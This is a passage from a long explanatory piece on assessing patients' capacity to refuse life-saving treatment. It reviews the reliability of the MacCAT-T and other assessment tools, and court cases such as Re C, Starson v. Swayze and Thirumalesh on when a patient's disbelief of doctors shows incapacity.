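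Setting a separate pass mark for each scale would avoid the problem with totals, but who passes would depend on how the marks were chosen. One method bases them on healthy people's scores, and another on experts' judgments of which patients seem capable. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, a study of consent to research, applied both methods to the same 37 people with Alzheimer's disease. Thirty-one failed on at least one ability when the marks came from healthy people's scores, compared with 23 when they came from experts' judgments.

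A fixed cutoff score would also not account for how complex the decision is. A score of 3 out of 6 for understanding might be enough for a simple choice with one important fact, but too low for a choice between three operations. The MacCAT-T standardizes the evidence, but the assessor still has to judge capacity by considering the scores together with a clinical interview, the patient's records and the demands of the decision.

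### The 1997 study

Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi (1997) tested the MacCAT-T on 40 patients who had recently entered hospital with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, a related illness that also affects mood. They compared the patients with 40 matched people in the community who had no mental illness.

To check the scoring, two research assistants and one of the tool's developers rated 20 people from each group. Their agreement was high on all four abilities. The intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.99 for understanding, 0.97 for expressing a choice, 0.91 for reasoning and 0.87 for appreciation. Appreciation unsurprisingly came last, since the assessor must judge whether a patient's belief about herself is reasonable, whereas understanding can be checked against a list of disclosed facts.

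As a group, the patients did significantly worse than the comparison group on understanding and reasoning, but many did just as well. About a third scored above 5 out of 6 for understanding, and 78% scored full marks for appreciation, but 15% scored 0 or 1 out of 8 for reasoning. Patients with disorganized thinking, hallucinations or disorientation tended to do worse. A diagnosis of schizophrenia is therefore a poor substitute for an assessment, which supports the Law Commission's case against the status test.

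The scores may also depend on when the interview takes place. Bilanakis and colleagues interviewed 39 psychiatric inpatients in Greece within 72 hours of admission, and only 38.5% scored full marks for appreciation, about half the rate in the American study. The American researchers had waited an average of 4.2 days, and the Greek group suggested that a few more days of intensive treatment might explain the gap. The Greek sample also included people with other diagnoses, so timing may not be the whole explanation. The three Greek psychiatrists agreed almost perfectly on the ratings, with correlations of at least 0.96 on every scale.

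### Do two assessors reach the same finding?

In the Greek study, one psychiatrist interviewed each patient and the other two rated the recording, so all three judged the same answers to the same questions. On a ward, a second assessor explains the facts in different words, asks different follow-up questions and may meet the patient on a better or worse day. The decision that matters there is whether the patient has capacity, and the scale scores don't determine that.

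The Maudsley study came closer to ward conditions. Between October 2003 and February 2004, two researchers separately assessed 55 newly admitted psychiatric patients with the MacCAT-T and a clinical interview, usually within a week of each other. Neither knew the other's finding. One judged that 24 patients lacked capacity and the other 25, and they agreed on 91% of the patients.

Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Two assessors who each found incapacity in about 45% of patients, but picked them at random, would still agree about half the time. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible:

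kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two researchers, that is (0.91 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The assessors agreed less on the separate scales than on their overall findings. Kappa was 0.71 for appreciation, 0.65 for understanding, 0.54 for reasoning and 0.33 for expressing a choice. The clinical interview probably helped them reach the same overall finding despite these differences. They also agreed less with the ward's own staff, with an average kappa of 0.51 when the researchers asked a member of the clinical team, usually a nurse, whether each patient had capacity.

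A panel of three psychiatrists and a psychologist then read the transcripts. For the first set of interviews, they had only the transcripts, and their average agreement was 0.60, with one pair as low as 0.32. For the second set, the researchers added a summary of about 200 words describing why the patient had come into hospital, their psychiatric history and any risk of harm. Agreement rose to 0.84. The extra information may have made the patients' answers easier to interpret, and the panel had also had practice by then. But knowing that a patient has a long psychiatric history could lead every assessor toward the same finding for reasons unrelated to the patient's answers. The study cannot separate these explanations.

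The panel members discussed the cases that had divided them and found that they disagreed mainly about how much inconsistency to allow. Some thought a patient could reason if she gave sensible answers at some point in the interview and they fitted her final decision. Others thought that anything more than a trivial contradiction showed incapacity. Similarly, some thought a patient who briefly acknowledged his illness had shown that he could appreciate it, while others thought his wavering showed that he could not. The MacCAT-T made these contradictions easy to see, but the assessors still had to decide how many to allow. In two of the 55 cases they never reached a unanimous finding.

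These results may not hold for patients who refuse life-saving treatment, for two reasons. First, more than half of the 127 patients the researchers approached did not complete the study. Thirty-nine refused, and staff judged others too disturbed to take part or could not establish that they agreed. Participants and non-participants had similar diagnoses, but people who refuse to be interviewed may be harder to assess than people who agree to two interviews. Second, the researchers made "no treatment" the alternative to medication, and patients had trouble with its risks and benefits. People generally find it harder to reason about the absence of a harm than about the presence of a benefit. A patient who refuses dialysis also has to reason about having no treatment, so she may find the interview harder than someone choosing between two drugs.

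Assessors also agree fairly well about patients with physical illnesses. Raymont, Buchanan and colleagues (2007), in *The inter-rater reliability of mental capacity assessments*, interviewed 40 medical inpatients at a teaching hospital, using the MacCAT-T and a second structured interview. A panel of experts read the transcripts and judged whether each patient had capacity. Their average kappa was 0.76. The patients they disagreed about scored between those everyone thought capable and those everyone thought incapable. A high average kappa can therefore leave considerable uncertainty about patients near the threshold, who are also the most likely to need a second opinion.

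Assessors can agree very little when they have no shared way of judging capacity. In *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease*, Marson and colleagues (1997) showed five experienced physicians videotapes of 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 16 healthy older people, all of whom had answered the same standardized interview. The physicians, who came from geriatric psychiatry, geriatric medicine and neurology, judged each person competent or incompetent. *Performing capacity evaluations*, a guide to assessment, reports that they agreed no more often than chance would predict (a kappa of about 0).

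The MacCAT-T alone does not explain why kappa was about 0 among Marson's five physicians and 0.82 between the two Maudsley researchers. People with mild Alzheimer's disease are more likely to be near the threshold for capacity than a mixed group of psychiatric patients, and the physicians came from different specialties. But a systematic review of studies in psychiatry, cited by Bilanakis and colleagues, found a median kappa of 0.81 when assessors used a structured tool. The Maudsley researchers also worked closely together, while Marson's physicians had only a videotape and their own idea of competence. Assessors apparently need to agree on what counts as a good answer, as well as ask every patient the same questions.

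### Agreement is not accuracy

When agreement is high, two assessors would probably reach the same finding about a patient, but that finding could still be wrong. If every assessor on a ward treated refusal as proof of incapacity, they would agree perfectly about the patients who refused, but would deny the capable ones their right to refuse.

No scan or later event can show whether a patient truly had capacity, so researchers cannot check a capacity assessment the way they can check a blood test for infection against a culture from the patient. If Mrs. Pickering died a few weeks after refusing dialysis, as she predicted, her death would not show how well she had decided. A patient who is later glad that doctors overrode her refusal may have had capacity when she refused, because people with capacity can change their minds too. Measurement also cannot settle where the threshold for capacity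 belongs.

Kupsch, Gather and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of decisional capacity*, reviewed 23 tools for assessing capacity to consent to treatment, to see whether any would suit requests for assisted suicide. They found weaknesses in how researchers had tested most of them. Studies often report how well assessors agree and little else about reliability. To check whether a tool measures capacity, researchers have usually looked at how well its results agreed with experts' judgments or with an established test such as the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a general test of mental skills that was not designed to assess capacity.

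Most of the 23 tools draw on the four abilities but test them differently. Some test appreciation by whether patients acknowledge their illness, others by whether they can foresee the consequences of their decision, so a patient could pass one version and fail the other. In an earlier review, *Capacity to Consent to Clinical Research*, all 15 tools for treatment decisions measured understanding, but only nine appeared to cover all four abilities. The choice of tool can therefore affect the finding, as the choice of test did before the four abilities became standard.

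Kupsch and colleagues also noted that the MacCAT-T has no separate questions about the patient's values or emotions, and nothing about the assessor. The U-Doc, a Swiss form, covers the patient's values, life history and emotions, as well as pressure from other people. It also includes a reminder for assessors to examine their own biases. The reminder is easy to ignore, but it addresses a source of error that high agreement would not reveal, because assessors with the same values may make the same mistake.

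The MacCAT-T is still useful despite these limits because it records the questions and answers behind its scores. A colleague or a judge can see whether a finding of incapacity rests on an answer like "mine are only tired" or on a point lost for forgetting the word "dialysis". If Ms B's two psychiatrists had recorded her answers this way in April 2001, someone could have checked whether her abilities had changed or only the psychiatrists' opinion of her.

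### How often do patients lack capacity, and who notices?

Researchers recruited 302 patients as they arrived on acute medical wards over 18 months and found that at least 40% lacked capacity. Seventy-two of the patients were unconscious, severely confused or unable to express a choice. The researchers could not assess another 71, who refused to take part or spoke no English. They interviewed the remaining 159 with the MacCAT-T and found that 31% of them lacked capacity. The 40% figure is a minimum because it counts only the patients known to lack capacity.

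The patients' own doctors and nurses missed most of the less obvious cases. Among 50 interviewed patients who lacked capacity, the clinical team had recognized it in 12 (24%), compared with 42% in the studies that Barstow and colleagues cite. In the same literature, only about 3% of healthy older people lacked capacity, so incapacity comes with illness much more than with age alone.

In *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment*, Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues (2009) studied 195 patients within 72 hours of their arrival on a general medical ward in Lausanne, Switzerland. Thirty-eight were obviously incapable, for instance because they were unconscious or could not give their own name. A senior psychiatrist assessed the other 157 for the four abilities and found that 14 lacked capacity. In total, 52 patients (26.7%) lacked capacity.

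The researchers asked the ward staff for their opinions and gave the patients two tests, the MMSE and the Silberfeld questionnaire. The questionnaire uses short stories about imaginary patients and questions about the patient's own situation. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Fassassi and colleagues report.

| Who or what judged | Of 14 patients without capacity, how many were found | Of 143 patients with capacity, how many were wrongly judged to lack it |
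|---|---|---|
| Junior doctor | 5 | 5 |
| Nurse | 7 | 8 |
| Supervising doctor | 8 | 5 |
| Majority of these three | 11 | about 8 |
| MMSE, using the usual cut-off | 8 | 16 |
| Silberfeld questionnaire | 5 | 12 |

The three staff members assessed capacity best together. They disagreed about 22 patients, and the psychiatrist judged that half of these lacked capacity, so a split opinion is a simple and practical reason to ask for a specialist assessment.

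But the right-hand column matters more to a patient who refuses treatment. By majority, the team judged about 19 patients incapable, but the psychiatrist thought about eight of them had capacity. So roughly two in five findings of incapacity were false, even though the team was right about some 94% of the capable patients. The proportion is high because capable patients greatly outnumbered incapable ones once the obvious cases were excluded. With only 14 incapable patients and one psychiatrist as the standard, the exact numbers are unreliable, but they are still a good reason to do a full assessment before acting on a quick impression of incapacity.

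Fassassi and colleagues observe that busy clinicians often presume capacity unless a patient refuses treatment or is obviously impaired. If so, most patients whose incapacity goes unnoticed probably accept their doctors' suggestions. High rates of missed incapacity therefore do not show that doctors accept refusals too readily.

### A shorter tool and a misleading one

The Aid to Capacity Evaluation (ACE), the form that Tunzi recommends, is also about the patient's actual decision. The assessor asks about the medical problem, the proposed treatment, the alternatives, the option of refusing, and the likely consequences of accepting or refusing. The assessor also considers whether depression or psychosis is affecting the decision. The assessor then gives an overall opinion, from definitely capable to definitely incapable, rather than scoring each ability. This makes the ACE easier to use on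 an ordinary ward than the MacCAT-T, which, as Mather and colleagues note, needs a trained examiner, but it leaves a less detailed record of where the patient went wrong.

*Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?* (2011), a review of 43 studies, reports how well the ACE matches expert assessments. A result of incapacity was 8.5 times as common among patients without capacity as among patients with it, and a result of capacity was 0.21 times as common among patients without capacity as among patients with it. If 26% of the patients on a ward lack capacity, a result of incapacity raises the probability that a particular patient lacks capacity to about 75%, and a result of capacity lowers that probability to about 7%.

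These are useful shifts, but a quarter of the patients who test as lacking capacity would have it by the experts' standard. The starting figure of 26% also describes medical inpatients in general. Calculating the equivalent probability for patients who refuse life-saving treatment would require knowing how many of them lack capacity. Barstow and colleagues recommend the ACE to improve accuracy but grade that recommendation C, the lowest of the three grades in the rating system they use.

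The MMSE is quicker than either tool, but it does not cover the patient's illness or treatment. Someone who cannot remember three words or count backwards in sevens may still know that she is dying and that she wants to go home. In Lausanne, 16 of the 24 patients who scored below the cut-off had capacity.

The opposite mistake, assuming that a patient has capacity because she scores well on the MMSE, is easier to overlook. One Lausanne patient scored 29 out of 30. She was refusing investigation of a breast tumor because of delusional beliefs, and the psychiatrist found that she lacked capacity. Her memory and orientation were almost perfect, so a doctor who relied on the MMSE would have had no reason to ask what she believed about the tumor.

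## When does disbelieving the doctors show incapacity?

A patient's disagreement with her doctors most easily counts as incapacity when assessors test her appreciation. To show appreciation, she has to believe the facts, which usually come from the doctors whose advice she is refusing.

Requiring patients to believe a medical fact causes little trouble when anyone can see it, as with a blackened foot. But doctors also give diagnoses that other doctors might dispute and predictions that may turn out to be wrong. If patients had to believe everything they were told to have capacity, nobody could refuse treatment because they thought the doctors were mistaken. Courts in England and Canada have had to decide how much a patient must believe.

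### A man who would rather die with two feet

In September 1993, staff at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital in England, noticed that a patient had a swollen leg. The patient, known as C, was 68, had paranoid schizophrenia and had lived at Broadmoor for almost thirty years. A surgeon at a local hospital found gangrene and thought C would die very soon unless he amputated the leg below the knee. He put C's chance of surviving without amputation at no more than 15%. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one".

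For a short time, the Broadmoor authorities thought the amputation could go ahead if two surgeons agreed that C was unable to decide, but the surgeon would not operate without C's clear consent. C agreed to a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue. It succeeded, and the immediate danger passed. But the hospital refused to promise that it would never amputate, so C asked the High Court for an injunction.

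An independent psychiatrist told the court that C could take in and retain the information, even if he did not really believe it. The psychiatrist could not tell whether C's failure to believe that he might soon die came from his illness, from ordinary conviction or from both. C had delusions of persecution, but nothing suggested that he blamed the people treating him for the state of his foot. On balance, the psychiatrist thought C could decide. C's own psychiatrist thought he could not, but nobody had told her that the smaller operation had reduced the risk. The judge, Mr Justice Thorpe, thought her belief that C was about to die had influenced her view of his capacity.

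In *Re C* (1994), Thorpe divided the decision into three stages: taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it. He found that C believed the information "in his own way" and granted the injunction, which also covered any future amputation. *The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary in the Singapore Journal of Legal Studies, notes that English courts had found the patient incapable in every earlier case in this line.

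Thorpe therefore required belief but accepted a very loose form of it. Belief "in his own way" is a hard standard to apply to other patients, especially since the expert Thorpe preferred had doubted that C believed the information at all. C's statement that he would rather die than lose the foot is a firmer basis for the ruling, because it suggests he would have refused even if he had believed everything the surgeon told him. Mary Northern did not give her judges such a clear answer.

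### Rejecting the diagnosis

Scott Starson, a physicist, had often been in psychiatric hospitals since 1985, usually with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. After a court found him not criminally responsible for making death threats, a review board in Ontario ordered his detention for 12 months. His doctors proposed antipsychotic drugs, mood stabilizers and other medication, and he refused them all. His life did not depend on the drugs, but Ontario applies the same legal test to life-saving treatment. To have capacity, a patient must be able to understand the relevant information and appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of the decision.

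Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board found that Starson lacked capacity because his denial of his disorder was "almost total" and he did not appreciate the consequences of refusing. A judge overturned that finding, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld her decision by six votes to three in *Starson v. Swayze* (2003).

The majority did not require Starson to call his condition an illness. He knew that his brain did not work normally and what the medication was meant to do. The majority also distinguished failing to appreciate the consequences from being unable to appreciate them. The Board had found that Starson did not appreciate the consequences, but it had not asked whether the reasons showed that he was unable to. Nobody at the hearing had asked him whether he understood that his condition might get worse without treatment.

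Chief Justice McLachlin, dissenting, agreed that patients do not have to accept their doctors' diagnosis or recommendation. But she thought the Board had good evidence that Starson denied being ill at all and that his delusions kept him from considering whether medication could help. He had told his doctors, "You are a religion." When one of them tried to discuss the drugs' benefits, he said there were none and that all "chemicals" should be rejected.

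The judges disagreed more about Starson than about the role of belief. His case was difficult partly because psychiatric diagnoses are often controversial. As Banner and Szmukler point out in *‘Radical Interpretation’ and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* (2013), a patient who denies being mentally ill is not necessarily rejecting a true fact. The majority's distinction between failure and inability is useful because the assessor must find out why a patient disbelieves something in order to apply it. But an assessor can infer inability only from what the patient says and does. If several people have patiently explained the facts and the patient cannot consider them even as a possibility, inability is a reasonable conclusion.

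### A patient who wanted to live

Sudiksha Thirumalesh was 19 and had a rare, progressive disease of the mitochondria, the parts of cells that release energy. By the summer of 2023 she had spent almost a year in intensive care in Birmingham, England, on a ventilator and having dialysis every other day. She was fully conscious and spoke through a voice box. Her doctors believed she was near death and wanted to move her to palliative care, which meant ending dialysis and not resuscitating her if she had another major respiratory arrest. She told a psychiatrist, "I want to die trying to live." She wanted treatment to continue so that she could try to join a trial of an experimental drug in North America.

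Thirumalesh knew that her disease was progressive and might eventually kill her. But she did not believe that she had only days or weeks left, because she had survived two life-threatening episodes that July. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *Woman with mitochondrial disorder lacks capacity to decide to continue life support*, her doctors gave her a one in four chance of living until the autumn. She also blamed her breathing problems on the after-effects of Covid, although the medical evidence pointed to her underlying disease.

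Two psychiatrists told the Court of Protection, which decides such cases, that she had capacity. Only the hospital trust argued that she did not. Its lead consultant had found no sign of psychological disturbance or brain damage, but he thought she was deluded because she could not contemplate her own death.

In August 2023 Mrs Justice Roberts ruled for the trust. She held that patients can use or weigh information only if they believe it is reliable and true, and Thirumalesh did not believe her doctors. Nobody had diagnosed the impairment of mind or brain that the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also requires, but Roberts inferred one from a year of traumatic treatment, Thirumalesh's fear of dying and her "fundamentally illogical or irrational" refusal to consider the alternative. The Official Solicitor, who represented Thirumalesh, had objected that this reasoning was circular, because the trust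 used her beliefs to prove both that she could not decide and that her mind was impaired. Roberts replied that she also relied on the evidence of trauma.

Thirumalesh died on 12 September, before any court had decided what treatment was in her best interests. Her parents appealed, and the Court of Appeal set aside the finding of incapacity in *Thirumalesh Chellamal Hemachandran v Sudiksha Thirumalesh* (2024), so she is presumed to have had capacity until her death.

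Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity*, a blog post by a lawyer who acted for the charity Mind in the appeal, reproduces the main reasoning. Lady Justice King traced the belief requirement to a 2007 judgment that had misread an earlier one. In the earlier case, Butler-Sloss, who later decided Ms B's case, had said only that disbelief may indicate incapacity. King held that the Act does not require belief, and that a patient's disbelief is relevant but cannot by itself settle whether they have capacity. She also found that Roberts had not given sufficient reasons for rejecting the psychiatrists' shared opinion.

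Roberts had herself said that courts should be more careful when the disputed fact is less certain. That principle favored Thirumalesh on the most important question, which was how long she had left to live. The cause of her breathing problems was well established, but her doctors could only forecast how long she would live, and they had already underestimated it twice. Her wish to "die trying to live" also suggests that she might have made the same choice if she had accepted the forecast. According to King, the lead consultant virtually conceded at the hearing that he could not sustain the claim that she was delusional, and his real concern was which treatment would be best for her.

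In most disputes about capacity, the doctors want to treat and the patient refuses. Here the patient wanted to stay alive, and the doctors thought further treatment was wrong for her. An assessor who treats agreement with medical opinion as proof of capacity can therefore make the mistake even without an excessive wish to preserve life.

The same problem arises when the fact in dispute is the patient's own impairment. In the Court of Protection case *CT (Capacity), Re* (2025), a man in his fifties with a childhood brain injury had to decide whether to stay in hospital or return to living on the street. The first judge counted CT's mental impairments and their effect on his decisions among the facts CT had to weigh. On appeal, the Official Solicitor argued that, under this approach, CT would lack capacity because he could not weigh his impairment, and could not weigh it because he was impaired.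 None of the other parties opposed the appeal. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, insight and professional cultures* (2025) calls the appeal decision "in many ways the companion piece" to Thirumalesh's case.

### Which false beliefs should disqualify a patient?

After *Thirumalesh*, English assessors know that disbelief may show incapacity, but they still have to work out when it does. Lawyers and clinicians have proposed several tests. According to Banner and Szmukler, the developers of the MacCAT-T ask whether there is a "gross distortion of reality". Under the Mental Capacity Act, the test is whether an impairment of the mind or brain is the cause. Banner and Szmukler suggest asking whether the patient would revise the belief in response to evidence or argument. In a Canadian legal guide that McLachlin cited, the test is whether the choice is substantially based on a delusion.

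Four invented patients show how these tests work. All have kidney failure and refuse dialysis.

- A man with schizophrenia believes that the machine will replace his blood with a stranger's so that the hospital can control him. He wants to live.
- A lifelong Christian Scientist believes that only prayer can heal her.
- A man whose brother died after the same hospital had twice sent him home believes that its doctors have misread his blood tests.
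- A woman whose doctors give her kidneys a one in ten chance of recovering without dialysis is sure that they will recover.

| Patient | Is the belief patently false? | Does illness cause it? | Does it resist evidence? | Does the choice depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with a delusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes. He would accept dialysis if he trusted the machine. |
| Christian Scientist | Her doctors would say so | No | Yes | Yes |
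| Distrustful man | No. It is mistaken, but hospitals do misread tests. | No | No. He would believe a doctor from another hospital. | Yes |
| Woman who expects to recover | No. She may be right. | No | Unclear. No test can settle it yet. | No. She would refuse whatever the odds. |

If holding a patently false belief were enough to show incapacity, the Christian Scientist would probably lose her right to refuse treatment. The test also works only where the medical facts are well established, and a doctor who is certain that a kidney has failed can still be wrong about how long the patient will live.

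An assessor can distinguish the man with the delusion from the other three by asking whether illness causes the belief, but the answer is often hard to find. The independent psychiatrist in *Re C* could not tell, even after examining the question for a court. If the distrustful man also had schizophrenia, an assessor might attribute his distrust to the illness and never ask about his brother.

A drawback of this requirement is that it protects refusals based on misinformation. Suppose a website has convinced a man who needs dialysis that the treatment is a fraud. No illness explains his belief, so under the English Act his refusal stands, and he may die because of a falsehood. His doctors can argue with him, show him his results and find someone he trusts to explain them, but they cannot override him just because he remains unconvinced.

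An assessor can tell whether a belief resists evidence only after offering evidence that the patient has some reason to accept. For the distrustful man, that could be a second opinion from another hospital, but not the same results repeated by the same doctor. Stubbornness alone is weak evidence of incapacity, since healthy people also cling to mistaken beliefs.

To find out whether the choice depends on the belief, the assessor can ask, "Suppose the doctors are right. What would you want then?" C had already answered this when he said he would rather die than lose a foot. The woman who expects to recover may say she would refuse dialysis even if her kidneys had no chance of recovering. In that case, her optimism is no reason to take the decision away from her. The man with the delusion would want the machine, so his false belief is keeping him from something he wants.

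Each test is too broad or too uncertain to use alone. Requiring all four before a false belief disqualifies a patient is safer, and of these patients, only the man with the delusion would then lack appreciation. Some patients whose beliefs come from illness would keep their right to refuse because nobody could prove the cause. The presumption of capacity already carries that risk, since it leaves the decision with the patient when incapacity can't be proven.

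### Faith and delusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that assessors have to distinguish patients who reject a doctor's account for religious or cultural reasons from patients who have lost touch with reality. A Jehovah's Witness is usually easy to assess, since she can agree that a transfusion would save her life but refuse it because obeying God matters more to her. A Christian Scientist disputes the medical facts themselves, so she resembles a patient with a delusion if assessors consider only what she believes about her illness.

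The two beliefs differ in how they arose and how they fit into the person's life. The woman has believed in healing by prayer since childhood and has relied on it in earlier illnesses. She can explain what her doctors expect to happen and why she expects something else. The man's belief about the machine appeared when he became ill and has little to do with anything he thought before.

Other people also share her faith. Dr Mynors-Wallis, one of the psychiatrists in Thirumalesh's case, reasoned similarly. He accepted that her beliefs were false but did not consider them a delusion, because they came from, or matched, the views of people she loved and trusted.

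But if shared belief were the only test, it would protect members of an established church better than someone who had worked out a faith alone. A delusion can also be religious. If the Christian Scientist had never belonged to a church and had begun to hear God forbidding dialysis only last week, an assessor would need to know what else had changed in her life that week.

### Radical interpretation

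Many findings of incapacity do not require the assessor to judge the patient's beliefs. Banner, a philosopher, and Szmukler, a psychiatrist, cite a study of recently admitted psychiatric inpatients in which Szmukler was an investigator. Of the patients found to lack capacity, 60% clearly did not understand why they were being offered treatment or what it involved, could not retain the information long enough to decide, or could not make a choice. The other 40% presumably failed to appreciate or weigh the facts adequately, and the assessor's own view of a patient's beliefs matters more in judging those abilities. The proportions may differ among patients who refuse life-saving treatment on medical wards.

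In these harder cases, the four abilities may not settle whether a patient has capacity. A paranoid patient who thinks his doctors mean to harm him has a good reason to refuse their treatment, so one assessor may find that he reasons well. Another may find that he lacks appreciation because he cannot recognize that his belief is false. Banner and Szmukler draw on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who asked how anyone could begin to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language.

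Davidson called this "radical interpretation". Suppose the speaker makes the same sound whenever it starts to rain. To guess that the sound means "rain", the listener has to assume that the speaker has noticed the weather and is describing it correctly. More generally, the listener must assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are consistent and true of the world the two of them share. Davidson called this assumption the principle of charity. It allows for many mistakes, but the listener can recognize a mistake only when the beliefs surrounding it make sense.

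Banner and Szmukler similarly want assessors to ask how a strange belief fits with the patient's other beliefs, values, history and behavior, and whether it has some basis in the patient's situation, rather than judge it by its content alone. They intend this to help assessors judge whether a patient is appreciating or weighing the facts, not to replace the usual tests of capacity.

They illustrate the method with Mr Blythe, a composite of several real patients. He is a 52-year-old financial adviser who refuses psychiatric treatment because he thinks that nothing is wrong with him and that he could lose his job if he went into hospital. Over three months he has flown to New York to see a favorite ballet dancer, put down a deposit on a Jaguar and phoned clients at one in the morning with investment ideas. He has an answer to each of the clinician's questions. When asked about the phone calls,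 he replies, "Would you mind being called if you were going to make a million?"

Each of his answers alone could sound like the confidence of a man in a competitive business, but the clinician's conversations with his wife and a senior colleague cast doubt on that explanation. He used to be fairly cautious, and his investment record is modest at best. He cannot say why he should now succeed, has no plan for heavy losses and has not considered that calls in the middle of the night might drive clients away. His wife, whom he describes as his only friend, has decided to leave him. Banner and Szmukler think this evidence may point to incapacity, but they do not reach a final conclusion.

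The same kind of inquiry could help the man whose brother died. If he told an assessor, "They'll kill me in here," he would sound paranoid until the assessor learned what had happened to his brother.

### Whose idea of what makes sense?

One objection to interpretation is that it brings the assessor's own norms back into the assessment. Davidson himself wrote that an interpreter has to read some of his own norms into the other person's words and actions. An assessor who searches a patient's whole life for inconsistencies will always find some, and may first notice the ones he disapproves of. Banner and Szmukler agree that treating every inconsistency as evidence of incapacity would set the standard for capacity too high for most people.

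Banner and Szmukler reply that assessors' views already influence findings of capacity, so it is better to acknowledge them than to pretend that the test is neutral. They also think the norms involved are modest. A patient's beliefs need to fit together broadly and bear some relation to the world, but they do not have to match the assessor's. A wider inquiry also gives the assessor more chances to make sense of an odd belief. The assessor should then check the conclusion with colleagues, people who know the patient or a court. They cite a proposal by Freyenhagen and O'Shea to include people with mental disorders in the oversight of these judgments.

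This is a good defense of looking for the reasons behind a refusal, but a weaker one of overriding it. Mr Blythe's sudden change in priorities counted against him, yet people also change their priorities after a religious conversion or after learning that they are dying. His wife knew him well, but she had also locked him out of the house after an argument. Colleagues who share the assessor's norms may make the same mistake. Incoherence is therefore a reason to ask more questions, but a finding of incapacity should still depend on a particular belief that passes all four tests.

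The method also takes time. Banner and Szmukler expect some patients to need more than one interview, which an emergency department may be unable to provide. But an assessor who skips the conversation can get the answer wrong. Mynors-Wallis wrote his first report on Thirumalesh without speaking to her, because she had refused to see him. He concluded that she lacked capacity, relying on her age and on research about long stays in intensive care. About three months later, he met her and her parents and changed his mind. According to King, Roberts essentially adopted the first report and never explained why she preferred it to the second.

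## Can a patient pass the four tests and still be unable to refuse?

Some patients understand the facts, believe them, reason correctly from them, and refuse life-saving treatment because of what they want. Testing their beliefs will not reveal a problem. If such a patient lacks capacity, the problem must be in her emotions, her values or the choice itself, and assessors usually don't question any of these.

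Critics of the four abilities usually accept that a patient needs them, but argue that a few patients have all four and still cannot make the decision. In these cases, the critics say, doctors let patients die out of respect for a choice the patients were not able to make.

### Value neutrality

Value neutrality is the principle that assessors must not find a patient incapable because of her values or choices, however unusual. Rejecting the outcome test serves the same purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, doctors in the fairly recent past often assumed that a patient who refused beneficial treatment was incapable.

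Most theorists think assessors can respect this principle only by examining how the patient decides. They argue that because capable people sometimes choose death, the choice does not show incapacity, and assessors must therefore ignore it. That conclusion does not follow, because the choice could be evidence of incapacity without proving it. Several critics of the four abilities rely on this distinction.

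In practice, assessors look for what philosophers call internal rationality. The patient's beliefs and values must be consistent, she must be able to rank her aims and revise the ranking as things change, and she must see which option serves those aims best. By that standard, a patient may act on an aim that nobody else shares, provided her choice serves it.

### A fear stronger than the wish to live

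The psychiatrist Charles Culver and the philosopher Bernard Gert discuss a severely depressed patient whose doctors recommend electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a current through the brain of an anesthetized patient to cause a brief seizure. No other treatment has relieved her depression. She agreed to electroconvulsive therapy once before, and it helped, but now she is so afraid of it that she would rather die.

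The patient's logic is sound, since she wants above all to avoid the procedure and refusing it achieves that. Culver and Gert still think her choice should be grounds for finding her incapable, because they consider the choice itself irrational. To stop doctors from calling every refusal irrational, Culver and Gert would rely on how "most reasonable people would judge".

That safeguard protects some minorities better than others. Most people know about religious objections to blood transfusions and tolerate them. But they don't agree on how much suffering justifies stopping dialysis, so a patient who wants to stop cannot know whether her refusal will be accepted. Culver and Gert could reply that a refusal should stand wherever reasonable people disagree. But a patient's right to refuse would then depend on how many other people can imagine wanting the same thing.

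In the 1997 appeal case *Re MB*, which Boyle discusses, Butler-Sloss held that panic and irrationality do not amount to incompetence but may be "symptoms or evidence" of it. Before judging the outcome, an assessor could therefore ask the patient what she remembers of her earlier treatment and see whether she can discuss its benefits for a few minutes without becoming too afraid to continue. If she can't, she is unable to compare her options and fails the existing test of reasoning, so no new test is needed. If she can, and still says she would rather die, her choice fits her present priorities. Fear may have changed those priorities, but that would be hard to prove, and internal rationality does not require priorities to be long-held.

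### Depression and the future

Her depression may be a stronger reason for doubt than her fear, but depressed patients often do well on tests of the four abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites several studies in which they were often capable and compared well with matched controls.

Critics object that these studies relied on instruments like the MacCAT-T. They argue that someone who felt nothing would not care what happened to her, and so would have no basis for preferring one option to another. Severe depression can take away much of a patient's concern for her own life without affecting her memory or logic. She may understand and believe that refusing a treatment will probably kill her, and not mind. An assessor who tests only the four abilities will find nothing wrong. If the critics are right, high scores among depressed patients are weak evidence that they have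 capacity, because the tests don't measure this loss of concern.

Sullivan and Youngner (1994) argued that depression can leave a patient's understanding of the medical facts intact while impairing her appreciation of their personal importance. But they held that a diagnosis of major depression is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that her decision-making is impaired. In their view, once doctors have treated her as well as they can and found her competent, it may be right to honor her wish to die.

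If a capacity test includes emotions, it is hard to decide which ones should count against the patient. Strong feelings can improve or impair a decision, and people tend to blame emotion when they dislike the result. Requiring normal emotional responses could also take decisions away from autistic people, whose responses may differ from the norm even when they are able to decide.

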